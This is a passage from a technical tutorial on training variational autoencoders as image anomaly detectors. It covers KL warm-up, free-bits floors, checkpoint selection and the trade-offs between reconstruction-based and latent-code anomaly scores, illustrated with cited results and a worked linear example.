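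| Ramp (steps) | Yahoo KL | Yahoo MI | Yahoo NLL | Yelp KL | Yelp MI | Yelp NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 328.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 357.9 |
| 50,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 328.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 357.7 |
| 100,000 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 327.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 356.8 |
| 120,000 | 7.8 | 3.2 | 327.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 356.9 |

Between the shortest and the longest ramp, the number of active dimensions rose from 0 to 18 out of 32 on Yahoo and from 1 to 6 on Yelp. The likelihood also improved, so the collapsed models had missed a better solution. But the last 20,000 steps of ramp helped little. On Yahoo, they added 3.5 nats to the KL term but only 0.6 to the mutual information, and the likelihood did not improve. On images of handwritten characters, the 120,000-step ramp gave more mutual information than the 50,000-step one but a slightly worse likelihood (89.32 against 89.15).

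The two studies are compatible. With a large fixed decoder variance, as in some of Lucas and colleagues' models, the final objective favours collapse, so collapse returns however the KL weight is raised. The Yahoo model had a better solution available, and training reached it when the weight rose slowly enough. However, in the text experiments, He and colleagues halved the learning rate whenever the validation loss stalled for two epochs. If the rate was already low when beta reached 1, longer training might have removed some of the remaining information.

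*Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) reports that with warm-up alone, the KL term normally still vanishes as the weight reaches 1. To prevent this, the engineer must also stop training early or use word dropout, which hides some of the preceding words from the decoder. Bowman and colleagues combined warm-up with word dropout, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of warm-up. Their model kept a KL term of 2 nats per sentence on a standard collection of English text, but its bound on the test likelihood was slightly worse than the likelihood of a language model without a latent code (a negative log-likelihood of at most 101 nats, against 100).

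Sønderby and colleagues isolated the effect of warm-up by adding it to VAEs that already used batch normalisation, a method of rescaling a network's internal values during training. On images of handwritten characters, warm-up raised the log-likelihood from −105.6 to −104.5 for a model with one latent layer, and from −105.5 to −102.5 for a model with five. Without warm-up, the four extra layers had improved the log-likelihood by only 0.1. Warm-up also produced more active units early in training, some of which the model gradually pruned later.

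The evidence for cycles is more modest. Fu and colleagues compared their schedule with a single ramp of 10 epochs in runs of 40 epochs, using the text collection Bowman and colleagues had used. Cycles raised the KL term from 0.9 to 2.0 nats but improved the ELBO by only 0.17 nats. The KL term rose more in a VAE that generated replies in telephone conversations, from 0.27 to 4.1 nats, and the replies became more varied. All these decoders generate text word by word, so the results are limited evidence of how cycles would affect a guard with an ordinary image decoder.

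### When warm-up speeds up learning

Warm-up may help training reach its end point sooner, even if it leaves that end point unchanged. Ichikawa and Hukushima analysed a linear VAE with a single latent dimension, a fixed decoder variance and the schedule β(t) = tanh(γt), where a larger γ means a faster rise. They proved that training has the same steady state with this schedule as with β fixed at 1.

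Annealing's effect on training speed depends on two rates. Near the end of the schedule, the gap between beta and 1 shrinks in proportion to e^(−2γt). The VAE approaches its steady state at its own rate, which depends on the data and the learning rate. Annealing slows training if 2γ is below that rate, because beta's approach to 1 then limits convergence. If 2γ is higher, the final approach is as fast as without annealing. With signal strength, noise strength and learning rate all equal to 1, the boundary lies at γ = 0.19, where one unit of time is N training examples and N is the number of input dimensions.

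Their numerical solutions also showed a best value of γ, at which the model came close to the steady state sooner than with beta fixed at 1. The analysis assumes that training uses each example only once, so we can't use the formula to set a schedule for a deep network trained for hundreds of epochs. But the analysis does show that a slower ramp isn't necessarily safer.

*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) studies a related failure, in which an approximation to a mixture of Gaussians misses some of the clusters. In its theoretical analysis, with an exponential schedule that starts from a low enough weight, the probability of this failure depends only on how fast the weight rises, and a slower rise makes it less likely. Missing a cluster is a different problem from posterior collapse, so this result is at most a hint about VAEs.

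### Choosing the length

A warm-up over the first tenth of training is a common starting point. Sønderby and colleagues used 200 of 2,000 epochs, and Lucas and colleagues used 100 of 1,000. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2021) raised beta from 0.1 to 1 over the first 10 of 100 epochs in *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder*. They also criticise warm-up because each problem and each model needs its own hand-made schedule, and the differences between He and colleagues' datasets support this criticism.

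Setting T in steps is safer than setting it in epochs, because the length of an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. With 8,413 training images, as in the sunny highway test, and batches of 64, ten epochs are only about 1,300 steps, and the 100,000 steps that worked on Yahoo would take about 760 epochs. An image VAE with a simple decoder may well need far fewer steps, but this has to be tested. A reasonable procedure is to train with T at a tenth of the planned steps, double it, and keep the longer ramp only if the held-out ELBO improves. Each run needs enough training after the ramp for the KL term to settle, because if training stops when beta has just reached 1, the model may be about to collapse.

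A very small constant beta is not a substitute for warm-up. In *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018), a text VAE with a constant weight of 0.001 behaved like an ordinary autoencoder. When Fu and colleagues used a single ramp but stopped it halfway, at a beta of 0.5, the KL term rose from 0.9 to 9.6 nats, but the ELBO fell from −102.6 to −107.0.

### Reading the curves

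During training, the engineer should plot beta, the unweighted KL term for each latent dimension, the mutual information and the held-out ELBO. The KL term alone can be misleading. On the Yelp dataset, He and colleagues saw it rise during warm-up while the mutual information stayed small, and the model later collapsed.

In a healthy run, the KL term spikes early, drops as beta rises and then slowly recovers, as Bowman and colleagues described. A ramp is probably too short if the KL term drops to zero and stays there, and if a longer ramp gives both more active dimensions and a better ELBO. A ramp is probably too long if the mutual information levels off well before beta reaches 1, or if training ends while the KL term is still falling.

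In a third pattern, a dimension vanishes at about the same value of beta however long the ramp is. In the linear example, the smallest direction vanishes at beta = 0.5 whether the ramp takes 1,000 steps or 100,000. Plotting the KL terms against beta as well as time makes this easy to see. The dimension has probably crossed the collapse threshold, which suggests that the settings are the cause, not the schedule. The options are to lower or learn the decoder variance, accept the loss of the dimension, or change the objective, for instance with free bits, which can be combined with warm-up.

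Most training programs save the model at intervals and keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. During warm-up, this rule selects the wrong model because the loss changes with beta. The linear example shows this error. Its loss is the negative training objective without constants, and its decoder variance is again 0.5.

| Checkpoint | Reconstruction loss | KL term | Loss with its own beta | Loss with beta = 1 |
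|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta = 0.1 | 0.15 | 4.49 | 0.60 | 4.64 |
| Beta = 1 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 2.64 | 2.64 |

The early checkpoint has a much lower weighted loss than the later one, 0.60 against 2.64, but its ELBO, with the KL term at full weight, is 2 nats worse. Lucas and colleagues point out that the weighted objective isn't a lower bound on the log-likelihood while beta is below 1. The program should therefore compute the validation loss with beta at its final value throughout, and start early stopping only once the ramp is over. With a cyclical schedule, it should compare checkpoints from the ends of cycles.

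## Free bits: a minimum of information in the latent code

Free bits changes the VAE's training objective so that each part of the latent code can carry a little information without increasing the KL penalty. Warm-up lowers the weight on the whole KL term at first and then restores it to its full value, whereas free bits sets a floor on the term. If the floor stays in place to the end of training, it can keep a latent dimension active that would collapse under the ordinary objective.

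Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016) introduced free bits for a deep image model in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*. They had found that training on the ordinary ELBO often got stuck close to full collapse, and they wanted a remedy that did not depend on a schedule.

### How the floor works

Kingma and colleagues divide the latent dimensions into K groups and choose a floor λ, in nats. For a minibatch M, the small set of examples used in one training step, the objective is

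$$\tilde{J}_\lambda = \mathbb{E}_{x \in M}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\lambda,\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in M}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z_j|x)\,\|\,p(z_j))\big]\Big)$$

As long as a group's average KL is below λ, the maximum is the constant λ. Its gradient is zero, so only the reconstruction term acts on the group. More information usually improves reconstruction, so the KL rises. Above λ, the KL counts in full again, and it keeps rising only if each further nat improves the reconstruction term by more than one nat. Otherwise it stays at λ.

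The larger of λ and the KL is never smaller than the KL, so this objective never exceeds the ELBO. It is therefore still a lower bound on the log-likelihood, unlike the weighted objective used during warm-up.

However, the floor only removes a penalty. A KL term at the floor doesn't prove that the code is informative, so the mutual information is still worth plotting.

Kingma and colleagues tried floors from 0 to 8 nats per group on CIFAR-10, where their models scored between 3.11 and 3.74 bits per dimension. Floors between 0.125 and 2 nats improved the result by more than 0.1. In a 24-layer network, the floor also led the model to use its latent layers more fully.

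### The linear example with a floor of 0.5 nats

In the linear example, an active direction has a squared error of βv and carries 0.5 ln(L/(βv)) nats. A direction that carries R nats therefore has a squared error of L·e^(−2R). The results below use v = 0.5, β = 1 and a floor of 0.5 nats per dimension.

| Data variance L | KL, no floor | KL, floor | Squared error, no floor | Squared error, floor | Equivalent beta |
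|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The first direction already carries more than 0.5 nats, so the floor has no effect on it. The other two settle exactly at the floor. For each direction, the last column gives the constant beta that would produce the same solution in that direction alone. A floor acts like a separate KL weight for each dimension, lowest where the data vary least. Unlike warm-up, it changes the optimum, so the direction with the least variance stays active however long training lasts.

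The extra information raises the negative ELBO, without constants, from 2.64 to 3.00 nats. Only 0.08 nats of this increase is a loss of likelihood. The other 0.28 is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior, which arises because the floor favors an encoder that is more precise than the decoder's noise justifies. In the smallest direction, the encoder's variance is 0.37, while the true posterior's is 0.76.

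In a guard, the floor changes which score shows a fault. In the example from the discussion of collapse, the faulty input lies at 1.5 in the smallest direction and the normal input at 4 in the largest.

| | KL term, no floor | KL term, floor | Squared error, no floor | Squared error, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal input | 2.45 | 2.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Faulty input | 0.70 | 3.81 | 2.25 | 0.30 |

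The KL columns show the encoder's KL with no floor applied. When the model is trained with the floor, the KL term ranks the two inputs correctly, but the model has learned to reconstruct the fault, so the two reconstruction errors are nearly equal.

### One floor or many

Kingma and colleagues group dimensions that share parameters, such as all the positions in one feature map (a grid of values computed by the same filter). If no dimensions share parameters, each gets its own floor. A single floor on the total KL is looser because the strongest directions alone can meet it. In the linear example, a floor of 1.5 nats on the total gives 1.10 nats to the first direction, 0.40 to the second and none to the third. The third becomes active only if the total floor exceeds 2.08 nats.

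*A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019) compares the two kinds of floor on VAEs with 32 latent dimensions. With a target of 3 nats, both models ended with a total KL of just under 3. The floor on the total left 3 dimensions active and gave the better reconstruction. The floor per dimension left all 32 active, with about 0.09 nats each. The linear model also reconstructs better with a floor on the total. At a total of 2.04 nats, its squared error is 0.77 with that floor and 0.96 with floors per dimension.

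Neither choice is always right for a guard. A floor per dimension preserves weak directions in which a fault may appear, but it also keeps surplus dimensions active that the ordinary objective would have switched off, and these may then encode noise.

A hierarchical VAE can have a separate floor for each layer. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) allows 2 nats per layer, shared among the layer's dimensions. In its model for small greyscale images, the lowest layer has 1,568 latent dimensions and the highest has 8, so the floor is about 0.001 nats per dimension in the lowest layer and 0.25 in the highest. It therefore mainly protects the top of the hierarchy, where collapse is most likely.

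The effect of the floor also depends on whether it applies to the average KL or to each example's KL. In the smallest direction of the linear example, the KL is 0.18 nats for an input at the mean, 0.5 at one standard deviation and 1.45 at two. The average is 0.5, so a floor of 0.5 nats on the average adds no penalty for any of these inputs. A floor on each example, as Li and colleagues write theirs, would penalize the third input for the 0.95 nats above the floor and would not reward the first for staying below it. This discourages the encoder from giving rare inputs unusual codes. However, an average over a small minibatch is noisy, and near the floor the KL gradient may switch on and off from one step to the next.

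### Smoothing the corner

This switching comes from the sharp corner in the objective, where the weight on the KL term jumps between 0 and 1. In *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) replaced the jump with soft free bits. They multiply the KL term by a weight γ of at most 1 and adjust γ during training. If the KL falls below the target λ, they lower γ by 10%. If it is more than about 5% above the target, they raise γ by 10%. Every tolerance they tried, from 3% to 30%, improved the results.

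In the linear example, the weight γ settles at the value where the KL equals its target. A single γ for the whole code therefore has the same optimum as a floor on the total KL. A target of 1.5 nats gives γ = 0.89.

For small black-and-white images, Chen and colleagues used ordinary free bits with a floor of 0.01 nats per pixel, or 7.84 nats for a 28 by 28 image. This kept the latent code in use early in training. On handwritten digits the trained model used 13.3 nats, so by then the floor was probably no longer affecting the result.

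*Learning deep autoregressive models for hierarchical data* (Andersson, Wahlström and Schön, 2021) proposed linear free bits. Below the floor λ, this method multiplies the KL gradient by KL/λ instead of setting it to zero, so the penalty grows steadily from nothing to full strength. As a result, λ is no longer a true floor. In the linear example with λ = 0.5, the second direction settles at 0.43 nats and the third at 0.18, where the weakened penalty balances the gain in reconstruction. Both stay active. All the paper's experiments on speech and handwriting used linear free bits, so they don't show whether the method works better than ordinary free bits.

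### Building a positive KL into the model

Two other designs leave the objective alone and restrict the encoder, so that the KL cannot reach zero. The delta-VAE chooses the encoder's distribution and the prior from families that cannot match. The simplest way is to fix the encoder's variance. With s² = 0.159 and a standard Gaussian prior, the KL is at least 0.5 nats whatever mean the encoder returns:

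$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.5\,\mu^2 + 0.5\,(0.159 - 1 - \ln 0.159) \ge 0.5$$

The encoder can still return a mean of zero for every image, in which case the code carries no information despite its positive KL. But the KL includes the 0.5 nats either way, and the code has little noise, so using it adds only 0.5μ² to the KL.

A batch-normalised encoder rescales the means instead. In each latent dimension, it shifts and stretches them so that across a minibatch they have a fixed average b and a fixed standard deviation g. The average KL then satisfies

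$$\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}] = 0.5\,(g^2 + b^2) + 0.5\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\big] \ge 0.5\,(g^2 + b^2)$$

because the second term is never negative. With g = 1 and b = 0, the guaranteed minimum is again 0.5 nats. Here the means have to differ between inputs, so a constant code is impossible. The decoder may still ignore the differences. In operation, a guard with such an encoder should normalise with averages saved from training. If it used the current batch, one strange image could change the scores of all the others.

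### Floors, warm-up and pretraining on text

Li and colleagues also tested whether a floor works better combined with other remedies. In their pretraining, they first train the VAE as a plain autoencoder, without a KL term, then keep the encoder and restart training with a new decoder. The table gives results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts each word. They estimated it from the log-likelihood with 1,000 samples per text instead of from the ELBO. Lower is better for perplexity, reconstruction loss and negative ELBO.

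| Training | Perplexity | Reconstruction loss | Active dimensions | KL term | Negative ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 101.39 | 101.27 | 0 | 0.00 | 101.27 |
| Warm-up | 101.40 | 101.28 | 0 | 0.00 | 101.28 |
| Floor on the total, 3 nats | 99.62 | 98.52 | 3 | 2.95 | 101.48 |
| Floor per dimension, 3 nats in all | 100.50 | 99.94 | 32 | 2.96 | 102.90 |
| Pretraining | 102.26 | 101.46 | 0 | 0.00 | 101.46 |
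| Pretraining and warm-up | 97.74 | 99.67 | 2 | 1.01 | 100.68 |
| Pretraining, warm-up and floor per dimension, 4 nats in all | 96.17 | 96.91 | 32 | 4.99 | 101.90 |

With pretraining alone, the model collapsed as soon as it trained on the full ELBO. A pretrained encoder starts with a KL far above any reasonable floor, so a floor alone does not protect it at first. Li and colleagues therefore raised the KL weight from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs. After that, the floor kept the code from collapsing.

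On the Yahoo text, the combination again kept all 32 dimensions active and reduced perplexity from 61.5 to 59.2, while a floor on the total KL without the other two measures gave slightly worse perplexity than the ordinary VAE. The information in the codes also seems useful. A simple classifier trained on the combined method's codes for 100 labelled Yelp reviews reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for an ordinary VAE and 78.4% for a plain autoencoder.

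The last row of the table has the best perplexity but a worse ELBO than the collapsed VAE. This can happen because a floor widens the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, as the linear example showed. An engineer who compares floors by ELBO alone may reject the better model, so it helps to estimate the log-likelihood with many samples as well.

### A complete recipe from an OOD detector

Havtorn and colleagues built their hierarchical VAE to detect OOD images. They trained it for 2,000 epochs in batches of 128, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003. If both schedules start at the first epoch, training has three phases.

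| Epochs | KL weight | Floor per latent layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | Rises to 1 | 2 nats |
| 201–400 | 1 | Gradually removed |
| 401–2,000 | 1 | None |

They also added skip connections, which link each latent layer to the one two levels above and the input to the second layer. Information can then reach the upper layers without passing through every layer in between. The encoder's distributions start out as standard Gaussians. Training took about two days on a single consumer graphics card.

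In this recipe the floor is temporary. The model trains on the ordinary ELBO for the last 1,600 epochs, so the floor no longer changes the optimum. A direction that improves reconstruction by less than it adds to the KL term can then collapse again, as the smallest direction would in the linear example with v fixed at 0.5. A temporary floor is best understood as warm-up applied to each layer separately. Andersson and colleagues also let their floor fade, halving it every 300,000 training steps.

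The recipe combines a floor, warm-up and skip connections, so the detector's good results don't show how much the floor contributed. The recipe is still a reasonable starting point for a hierarchical guard. For a VAE with one latent layer, the floor per dimension can start at about 0.1 nats. If many dimensions then end up exactly at the floor, the engineer should train again with a lower floor or a shorter code and check whether the likelihood improves.

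### A recent model that did better without a floor

Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, tested warm-up and free bits in a different kind of model, which hides parts of an image and predicts their features, rather than their pixels, from the visible parts. A 128-dimensional latent code represents what the visible parts don't determine. The table shows a simple classifier's accuracy at recognising images from the learned features, averaged over three training runs. All tests of the free-bits floor used a warm-up over 30% of training.

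| Warm-up, share of training | Accuracy | Floor per dimension (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.9% | 0 | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.4% | 0.001 | 63.4% |
| 20% | 57.0% | 0.01 | 61.7% |
| 30% | 63.9% | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 100% | 59.4% | 0.5 | 57.7% |

Warm-up helped, and it worked best when it lasted three times as long as the usual tenth of training. The smallest floor improved a second accuracy measure, based on nearest neighbours, from 38.7% to 40.1%, but larger floors reduced both measures. Giakoumoglou and colleagues attribute this to the model's structure. The predictor also sees the visible parts of the image, so forcing more information into the code can add noise rather than useful information. The prior is also learned from the visible parts, so it can move towards the encoder's distribution, and the KL can shrink without the code losing information.

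A guard with an ordinary image decoder and a fixed prior has neither feature, and the experiment measured classification, not OOD detection. The result is more relevant to VAEs with autoregressive decoders, which also get information from outside the code. It is a good reason to compare any free-bits floor with a run that uses warm-up alone.

### Dropping the floor from test scores

The floor should apply only to the training objective. The guard should score inputs with the actual KL term, as Havtorn and colleagues do when they define their detection score from the plain ELBO. A floor in the score erases differences between inputs. In the smallest direction of the linear example, inputs at the mean and at one standard deviation have KL terms of 0.18 and 0.5 nats, but with the floor both would score 0.5.

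The minibatch version causes a worse problem. Its maximum depends on the average over the batch, so the same image could pass or trigger an alarm depending on which other images are scored with it. Many programs use one loss function for both training and evaluation, so the engineer should check that the floor is off during evaluation, including when the program computes the held-out scores that set the threshold and the validation loss that selects a checkpoint.

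## Scoring inputs by reconstruction error or latent code

A VAE guard can score an input by how much it differs from its reconstruction, or by how unusual its latent code is. Both scores come from the same trained network, but each misses faults that the other detects.

### Four scores and their costs

The simplest score is the squared reconstruction error. The guard uses the encoder's mean μ as the code, without a random draw, and decodes it once. If g(μ) is the centre of the decoder's output distribution, the score is

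$$S_{\text{error}}(x) = \|x - g(\mu(x))\|^2$$

An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, proposed a score that takes the encoder's uncertainty into account. The guard draws L codes from the encoder's distribution, decodes each one, and averages the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original input. With the sign reversed, so that a higher score again means a less familiar input, this is

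$$S_{\text{prob}}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(x|z_l), \qquad z_l \sim q(z|x)$$

An and Cho argue that an anomaly may have the same mean code as normal data but a wider distribution around it. Some of the sampled codes then decode to something very different from the input, which raises the anomaly score. Two slips in the paper can mislead implementers. An and Cho write in one sentence that inputs with a high reconstruction probability are anomalies, but their algorithm correctly flags inputs with a low one. They also describe averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, but the algorithm averages the probabilities themselves. Logarithms are safer for images, because a product of thousands of pixel probabilities can easily be too small for a computer to store.

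Computing the KL term for a single input requires only the encoder. This term is the same as the one used in training, but it isn't averaged over the dataset.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a code lies from the average code, relative to how much codes normally vary in that direction. If m and C are the mean and the covariance matrix of the encoder means for in-distribution data, its square is

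$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = (\mu(x)-m)^{\top} C^{-1} (\mu(x)-m)$$

This score compares a code with the codes that normal data produce, whereas the KL term compares it with the prior. It also accounts for correlations between latent dimensions, but it ignores the encoder's variance.

| Score | Work for each input | Stored with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | One encoder pass, one decoder pass | Nothing extra |
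| Reconstruction probability | One encoder pass, L decoder passes | Nothing extra |
| KL term | One encoder pass | Nothing extra |
| Mahalanobis distance | One encoder pass, one small matrix product | Mean and covariance of the codes |

With 32 latent dimensions, the covariance matrix has only 1,024 entries, so the main expense is running the decoder.

### What the decoder's output distribution changes

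Squared error and reconstruction probability rank inputs identically if the decoder is a Gaussian with a fixed variance and both scores use the mean code.

For black-and-white pixels, the usual choice is a Bernoulli distribution, which gives each pixel a probability of being white. Programs often apply the same formula to grey values between 0 and 1, which distorts the score because a perfectly reconstructed mid-grey pixel adds 0.69 nats to the error, while a perfectly reconstructed black or white one adds nothing. A foggy image could therefore score higher than a crisp one even if the VAE reconstructed both equally well.

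A decoder can also return a separate standard deviation σ for each input value. An error of 0.2 is then two standard deviations where σ is 0.1, but half of one where σ is 0.4. This is useful when the inputs have different units, as in the network traffic records that An and Cho also tested. For continuous inputs, the decoder returns a density, which changes with the unit of measurement and can exceed 1. With σ = 0.01, it is about 40 at the centre. The threshold therefore still has to come from held-out scores. An and Cho argue that a probability makes the threshold more objective, because 1% means the same for any data, but this does not apply to a density.

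### Shifts that each kind of score misses

The linear example shows what each score misses. As before, v = 0.5, beta = 1 and there is no free-bits floor, so the directions with variances 4 and 1 are active and the third has collapsed. Each row shows an input with coordinate 2 in one direction and 0 in the others.

| Data variance | Shift in standard deviations | Squared error | Half the squared latent mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
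|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the KL term depends on the input only through half the squared latent mean, because the encoder's variances are the same for every input and add a constant 0.70 nats. The guard must drop the collapsed dimension before computing the Mahalanobis distance, since the encoder mean never varies in that dimension and the covariance matrix therefore has no inverse.

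The reconstruction error barely increases with a shift in the first direction, which the code represents well. An input at 20, ten standard deviations from the mean, leaves a squared error of only 6.25. An input at 2.5 in the third direction leaves the same error, although it is five standard deviations out. The latent scores miss shifts in the third direction, because these don't change the code at all, but they grow large for shifts in the first. For the input at 20, half the squared latent mean is 44.

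Sampling the codes does not help in this example because it adds 0.69 to the expected squared error of every input, so the reconstruction probability ranks inputs as the squared error does. Sampling can change the ranking only if its effect differs between inputs, as it can in a nonlinear VAE. Adding half the squared latent mean to the squared error gives 0.5, 2 and 4, which puts the three shifts in the right order. With v = 0.5, this sum is the negative ELBO up to a constant, so it is a likelihood score.

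### Why a VAE can reconstruct what it never saw

A plain linear autoencoder projects every input onto the plane spanned by the strongest directions in the data. Bouman and Heskes (2025) proved in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that any point on this plane has zero reconstruction error, however far it is from the training data. The linear VAE behaves similarly, but the KL term shrinks its codes, so an eighth of any shift in the first direction remains as reconstruction error.

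Nonlinear networks can extrapolate in the same way. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Beyond the training data, there may be no more units to switch on or off, so the network becomes linear and the region of low error can extend far outwards. Sigmoid units level off at high and low inputs, which limits extrapolation. But Bouman and Heskes trained a sigmoid autoencoder on two separate clusters of points and found a band of low error in the empty space between them.

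They found both failures in image autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. One network, with a two-dimensional latent code, was trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded points on a grid across the latent space, then fed the images back into the network. One image, decoded from a point outside the region of normal codes, resembled none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with a minimum of 8.47 for the training images. A second network, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 for its training images.

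These images came from the decoder, so they show that blind spots exist but not how often a camera would produce such an input. The failures also depended on the digits and the random starting weights, and some blind spots disappeared in one epoch and came back in the next, so they are hard to rule out by testing on a few kinds of anomaly. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching a trained model for such images, using gradients if the latent space is too large to cover with a grid.

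A latent score would help with only one of these failures. The image outside the normal region had the code (−4.2, −5.2), and the blend had the code (0.535, −0.353). If these were latent means from a VAE with a standard Gaussian prior, half their squared norms would be 22 and 0.2, respectively.

Unfamiliar images can also consist of familiar parts. An and Cho trained VAEs on nine of the ten handwritten digits and treated the remaining one as the anomaly. The reconstruction probability achieved an AUROC of 0.917 when the anomaly was 0 and 0.921 when it was 2, but only 0.136 when it was 1, which means that 1s usually scored as more normal than the digits the VAE had trained on. An and Cho suggest that the VAE had learned the vertical stroke from other digits, such as 4, 7 and 9. A plain autoencoder did about as badly on 1s, with an AUROC of 0.135.

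The bottleneck may also be too wide. Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) point out in *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* that a plain autoencoder can easily become a general image compressor, which works just as well on new kinds of images. The free-bits floor had a similar effect in the linear example, where it activated the third dimension and cut the faulty input's squared error from 2.25 to 0.30. A narrow code makes general copying harder, but the digit networks that Bouman and Heskes tested still failed with only two latent dimensions.

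### Conditions for a reliable reconstruction error

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives two conditions under which reconstruction error is a valid measure of unfamiliarity. The input's code must lie in the region that in-distribution codes occupy, and the decoder must map every code in that region to an in-distribution output. When both conditions hold, the decoder reconstructs an OOD input as an in-distribution output, so the error is large. If the input's code lies outside the region, the decoder may reproduce the input accurately.

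The two conditions conflict. Compressing the codes into a small, well-filled region makes outliers easier to recognise, but too much compression prevents the decoder from reconstructing normal data. Zhou therefore reconstructs a classifier's internal features instead of the pixels, because features contain less irrelevant detail. The detector also checks whether the code looks normal.

Zhou also shows that inputs with small values tend to have small errors. An image of all zeros is the extreme case, because a network without bias terms (constants added at each layer) returns all zeros and reconstructs it perfectly. More generally, a ReLU network computes a linear function Γx + B for as long as the same units stay on, so

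$$\|x-\hat{x}\| \le \|I-\Gamma\|\,\|x\| + \|B\|$$

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and I is the identity matrix. The bound shrinks as the input gets smaller in magnitude, so a dark image may score low simply because it has little content to reconstruct. This may also have contributed to An and Cho's result for the digit 1, which has less ink than most digits.

The problem was severe for classifier features, which tend to be smaller for unfamiliar images. Zhou tested this with CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) as the in-distribution data and cropped photographs of scenes as the OOD data. An existing autoencoder method reached an AUROC of 0.700 when it reconstructed images but only 0.075 when it reconstructed features, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed. Dividing both the features and their reconstruction by the size of the original features raised the AUROC to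 0.981.

Zhou's model isn't a VAE and needs a trained classifier, so the figures don't transfer directly to a VAE guard. Normalising also discards information that a guard may need. In the linear example, every shift in the first direction scores 0.016, whether the input lies at 2 or at 20.

### Normal inputs that are hard to reconstruct

A guard can also raise false alarms on normal inputs that are complex. Matsubara, Hama and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem when inspecting machine parts, as they describe in *Deep Generative Model using Unregularized Score for Anomaly Detection with Heterogeneous Complexity*. The grooves of a screw hole look different depending on the light and the camera position, while the flat metal around the hole looks much the same in every image. A VAE can therefore give a normal groove a higher anomaly score than a scratched flat surface.

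Their decoder returns a standard deviation for each pixel, which splits the reconstruction part of the score in two:

$$-\log p(x|\mu) = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma_i^2) + \sum_i \frac{(x_i-g_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

The first sum is large wherever the decoder predicts large errors, so it mainly measures complexity. The second measures whether the actual errors are larger than predicted. Matsubara and colleagues train on the full ELBO but drop both the first sum and the KL term when they score an input. They call the remainder the unregularised score.

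Suppose a patch has 100 pixels, and the decoder returns σ = 0.05 on flat metal and 0.2 on a groove. A scratch causes errors of 0.3 in five pixels of a flat patch. The table leaves out the constant that contains 2π.

| Patch | Log-variance term | Normalised error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, clean | −300 | 50 | −250 |
| Flat, scratched | −300 | 138 | −162 |
| Groove, normal | −161 | 50 | −111 |

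The sum ranks the normal groove as the most anomalous patch, whereas the normalised error correctly picks out the scratch.

Matsubara and colleagues first tested the unregularised score on photographs of house numbers with small squares erased. With the same VAE, the AUROC rose from 0.745 for the negative ELBO to 0.943 for the unregularised score. For screw holes it rose from 0.735 to 0.869, and for gears, which look more uniform, only from 0.926 to 0.930. For these machine parts, they report each score at its own best settings, so the different latent sizes may account for some of the gain.

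All these anomalies were small defects in familiar objects. The method may miss a completely foreign image, because if the decoder returns a large σ for it, dividing by σ² shrinks the error. The method also needs a decoder with a variable σ, which brings back the risk of infinite densities that Dai and colleagues warned about. But a fixed σ doesn't remove the bias. Matsubara and colleagues found that a plain autoencoder, which in effect has a fixed σ, gave high scores to normal grooves that reflected the light. Its AUROC on the screw holes was 0.713.

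### Where latent scores fail

Latent scores usually count a code near the origin as normal, but such codes are rare when the latent space has many dimensions. Ascarate and colleagues point out that samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost all lie in a thin shell whose radius is about the square root of the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the squared distance from the origin averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14. A sampled code with a squared distance of 50 would be extremely unusual, yet any score that grows with distance from the origin would rate it as very normal.

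Comparing the code with individual training codes may not solve this, because two typical codes in 100 dimensions lie about 14 apart, while the unusual code lies only about 12 from a typical one. Ascarate and colleagues therefore change the training so that normal codes gather in a small region of the sphere. They then score an input by its average distance to the three nearest training codes, which requires storing all the training codes and searching through them.

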